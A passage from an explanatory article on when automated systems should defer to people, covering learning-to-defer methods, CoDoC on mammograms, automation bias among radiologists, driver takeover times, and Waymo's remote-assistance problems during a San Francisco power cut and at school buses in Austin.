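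| Type | Network's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right | Reject below 0.75 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | refer | answer |
| B | 0.85 | 0.95 | answer | refer |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | refer | refer |

With 100 images of each type, the fixed threshold leads to about 70 errors (45 + 15 + 10), and learning to defer leads to about 55 (40 + 5 + 10). The radiologist reads 200 images in both cases. Learning to defer leads to fewer errors because it leaves type A, which is hard for both the network and the radiologist, with the network and sends the radiologist type B, which the network classifies fairly well but the radiologist classifies better.

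*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a version with a fixed penalty for consulting the person, like k above. If the penalty is 0.12 of an error, the system should keep type B cases, because the radiologist's advantage on them is only 0.10, and still refer type C cases.

Training requires three things for every example: the image, the correct label and the person's own answer. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the network's ordinary classes and train it with the loss

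−ln(p_correct) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × ln(p_defer).

The second term is zero when the person was wrong, so the loss only trains the network to predict the correct class. If the person was right, the loss also rewards a high probability for "defer". If q is the true probability of a class and h is the person's chance of being right, the ideal network assigns a probability of q / (1 + h) to the class and h / (1 + h) to "defer". For type B, that is 0.85 / 1.95 = 0.44 for the network's best class and 0.95 / 1.95 = 0.49 for "defer", so the system refers the image.

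A simpler method trains one network to classify images and another to predict when the person will be right, then compares the two. According to Mozannar and Sontag, this wastes some of the classifier's capacity on cases the person will handle anyway. In their simulations, the data came from two groups, the person classified one of them well, and the classifier could only draw a straight boundary. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over training them separately. The advantage should shrink if the classifier is flexible enough to learn both groups well.

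Human answers are often the hardest data to collect. They have to cover easy images as well as difficult ones, because a clinic that records radiologists' answers only on referred scans can't learn how they would do on the rest. The data need to show only whether the person was right, not which wrong answer they gave, but in screening even that takes a biopsy or years of follow-up. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This provides more data but hides the weaknesses of the radiologist on duty.

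### People's error rate on the images they received

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method with real human answers on CIFAR-10, for which about fifty online workers had labelled each of the 10,000 test images. They picked one worker's answer at random for each image to represent an average person. They used half the images to learn when people make mistakes and the other half for testing.

The average person was right on 95.2% of images. With learned deferral, the network answered 52% of the images and got 99.2% of those right. The whole system was right on 96.3% of images. The separately trained version reached 95.1%, no better than having people label everything.

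These percentages imply that people mislabelled about 6.8% of the deferred images, more than twice their error rate of about 2.9% on the images the network kept. Their overall error rate was 4.8%. The earlier, invented example of radiologist A showed the same effect, but much more strongly. The workers labelled the images without knowing that a network would have rejected some of them.

### CoDoC and 25,856 British mammograms

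Hospitals usually buy a diagnostic network as a finished product that they can't retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, which learns when to defer to a clinician without changing the network. For each case in a tuning set, CoDoC needs the network's confidence score, the true diagnosis and the clinician's opinion. It estimates how the scores are distributed for each combination of diagnosis and opinion, and smooths the resulting curves because the set contains few cancers. It then uses the curves to find the scores at which clinicians do better than the network, and refers cases with those scores to a clinician.

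CoDoC doesn't receive the image, so it treats two scans with the same score alike, even if radiologists find one trivial and the other nearly impossible. Leibig and colleagues' two thresholds do the same. The two methods gave almost identical results when the tuning set was large, but CoDoC did better with small tuning sets, where a few unusual cases can shift a threshold a long way.

The British test used screening mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

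| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Network alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

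The last row is the strongest result. It beats double reading on both measures, finding about three more of the 414 cancers and sparing about 200 healthy women a recall, with 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped to develop CoDoC, reports 25% fewer false positives, but the rounded specificities in the table imply about 20%.

Dvijotham and colleagues also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. In the corresponding fifth row, specificity is 0.4 points higher than with double reading, but sensitivity is 3.2 points lower. On this test set, the system would miss about 13 more cancers and avoid about 100 false recalls, which is worse overall if a missed cancer is as bad as 100 false recalls.

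The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial networks that decide from a chest X-ray whether someone needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis, and it improved three of them. The other two barely improved, even when the researchers allowed up to ten separate score ranges for referral and let the method learn from the test answers. Those two networks were so much better than the radiologists that hardly any range of scores met the break-even condition. This result applies only to rules based on the confidence score, so a rule that also used the image might still find cases worth referring.

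Some of the samples were small. In an American test of 7,074 examinations, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, but the test included only about 30 cancers, so that sensitivity corresponds to one missed cancer.

All of these tests were simulations using old records, and Google paid for the study. The researchers combined the network's scores with opinions that radiologists had given while reading their normal worklists. No radiologist read a list of referred cases, so the study could not measure how well radiologists would read such a list.

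Later systems leave the same question open. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a 2025 successor for grading liver scarring, which reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the network was better at diagnosing early scarring, and deferral can exploit this kind of difference. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) addresses fatigue, another gap, because a reader who gets only difficult cases may tire sooner.

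### When half the scans show cancer

The PRAIM estimate for unread scans assumed that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as well without the easy ones. But they may adjust how suspicious they are, because cancers are more common among those scans.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested an extreme version of this. They gave three breast radiologists 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, without disclosing the proportion. The radiologists used double reading, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later.

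| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and subconsciously became more willing to recall women. That is plausible, but the study can't isolate this effect because the original readers were different people working under different conditions. They could see earlier images and the woman's history, and they knew that a false alarm would affect a real patient.

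Suppose a system refers 2,000 scans, 50 of which show cancer. If the radiologists shifted from the first row of the table to the second, they would find about 10 more cancers and recall about 600 more healthy women. The shift would probably be smaller in practice, because a real referred list would contain far fewer cancers than the study's 50%. Even so, the simulations in CoDoC and in Leibig and colleagues' study leave it out completely, because they reuse decisions from ordinary screening.

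### Following a wrong suggestion

AI support had the opposite effect on the radiologists in the Swedish study. The software used a threshold meant for ordinary screening, at which it flagged only 69% of the cancers. With its scores and marks on the screen, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, so they found 23 fewer overall. They also raised 71 fewer false alarms, so their total errors fell from 196 to 148.

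After seeing the AI information, the readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal and only six from normal to suspicious. Of the 168, 57 were assessments of cancers. The readers were most likely to change their assessment of scans they had rated only mildly suspicious, which are also the scans a system would be likely to refer. The session with AI always came second, so some of the changes may be due to reading the scans again rather than to the AI.

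Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
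|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This matters for deferral because a network is wrong much more often on the inputs it rejects. Suppose the clinic displays the network's answer on every scan. Based on the figures for very experienced readers, they would get about 80% of scans right if 5% of the network's answers were wrong, but only 68% if 40% were wrong, as might happen on rejected scans. It may be safer to refer a scan without showing the network's answer, as Leibig and colleagues assumed.

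Warning people that an AI's advice is unreliable may not stop them from following it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when trainee radiologists kept their classification but changed their confidence in it, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

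The damage is not always so large. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an X-ray reading experiment in which accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to abandon it. A clinic could do the same by showing the network's answer only after the radiologist has recorded one.

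In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) present a system that chooses whether to answer by itself, refer the image to a radiologist, or refer it with the AI's findings. They tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI, and describe this as the first test of learning to defer on medical images with real human readings.

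The network alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer was also 92.0% accurate. Adding the option of guidance raised accuracy to 97.5%, with the system referring 38% of cases.

A version that received only the name of the finding, such as "enlarged heart", and nothing about the image also reached 97.5%. It could only learn which of the three options worked best for each finding, so the impressive gain did not come from recognising hard images. The data set is also small, and Sun and colleagues had to merge the radiologists' answers into one imaginary reader because different radiologists had read different images. The radiologists had again read the images as part of an ordinary study, not as a list of cases that a network had rejected, so none of these medical studies measures the error rate required for the break-even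 condition.

### Drivers who have stopped watching

A radiologist is already looking at the scan when the system hands over a case. A driver who has been reading or watching a film first has to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel. Researchers usually measure this delay in simulators, as the time between the takeover request and the driver's first action.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 takeover experiments and found that drivers took a little under 3 seconds on average to take over. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover. They responded more slowly when holding a phone or tablet, and when the request was a visual message without sound or vibration. That last result is a reason to question Tesla's decision to remove the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert.

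The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor guide to how much time a car should allow them. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers in non-urgent conditions took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels between 57 and about 770 metres in that time. The UN regulation's 10 seconds would have been enough for most of those drivers but not for the slowest, so the car must still be able to stop by itself.

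Drivers can also take back control quickly and still drive badly. Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steady their steering. A driver who takes the wheel after 3 seconds may therefore count as a success in the timing data but still swerve into the next lane. If the car hands over because of an obstacle, the driver has to perform the most difficult manoeuvre in the seconds when they are least able to do it.

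Simulator studies probably overestimate how well people take over from automation. Volunteers expect something to happen and have usually used the automation for only minutes, while drivers on the road may have used it for months without incident. The driver at Williston should have been able to see the truck for more than twice the average takeover time, but he did not react. At Tempe, the alarm came too late for anyone to respond.

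### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Robotaxis have no driver, so they avoid the problem of driver inattention. They are supposed to handle failures and stop by themselves, but they can also request information or advice from a remote assistant. One assistant can serve many cars, as long as they don't all need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reports that 130,000 customers lost power at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

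Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such signals on the day of the outage. But a car sometimes asks a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage caused a spike in these requests, the assistants fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

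Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or assistants, but an example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once every 50 minutes on a normal day, they make 20 requests a minute, and an assistant is nearly always free.

During a power cut, the same cars might each send a request every five minutes, or 200 requests a minute in total, and the queue would grow by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

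In practice the queue would grow more slowly as it got longer, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. It would level off with 700 cars driving and 300 standing still, since 700 cars asking every five minutes send the 140 requests a minute that the assistants can answer. The average car would then wait a little over two minutes each time. That is not long for a passenger, but 300 stationary cars at the junctions of a city without traffic lights could block many streets.

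A moderate change can solve the problem. If the cars requested help every ten minutes instead of every five, they would send at most 100 requests a minute, and the queue would disappear. Keeping up with the original 200 requests a minute would take at least 100 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

The delay caused by a rejection therefore depends on how many other cars are rejecting inputs at the same time. If a person can reply within 30 seconds on a quiet day, asking for confirmation may be worthwhile even when the car is already 99% sure. If the reply takes several minutes and the car is blocking a junction, the car should ask only about more doubtful cases.

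Waymo paused its service during the outage and told the cars to pull over, then returned them to their depots in groups. It said the confirmation requests were a cautious measure from its early deployment that no longer suited the size of its fleet. It has since said it would give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and would revise its emergency procedures.

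Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but they also remove a check on the cars' decisions. This may make the cars less safe, depending on how often the assistants had been correcting them, and Waymo has not included that figure in its account. If the assistants confirmed the car's choice 999 times in 1,000, most of the delay did little to improve safety.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

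A prompt reply can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

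The car then asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No." The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

The car was stopped, as the law required, until the assistant answered. It could have waited until the bus withdrew its stop arms, which would have meant a short delay. Deferring to a person replaced that safe action with a dangerous one, so in this case the fallback caused the error. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer or determined a probable cause.

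A wrong "no" is also much more serious than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing the road rather than just delaying an empty car. One remedy would be to require a second assistant to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If each assistant wrongly answers "no" once in 100 cases and their mistakes are independent, both would do so once in 10,000. If a fifth of the mistakes have a shared cause, such as an unclear video image, the formula for two sensors gives about once in 480. The extra check would take up a second assistant's time, so it makes more sense for school buses than for every dark traffic light.

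The case was one of a series. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* says the agency opened its evaluation after a media report about a car in Atlanta in September 2025. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December for a software update, a month before the incident in Austin. School Bus Fleet reports at least 19 violations in Austin and says a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the industry's use of remote assistants. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin on 25 March 2026.

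In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency intends to issue safety recommendations. A software update can make the cars better at recognising buses or make them ask an assistant less often, but it won't correct an assistant who misreads the scene. The recommendations would therefore need to cover the assistants' training, the images they see and what a car may do based on a single reply.

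Remote assistance is better suited to decisions that can wait. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but still hit a child, who then walked to the kerb. The NTSB reports that the car stopped almost immediately, and that a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. The assistant had no time to help with the braking, and moved the car only after the child was out of its way.
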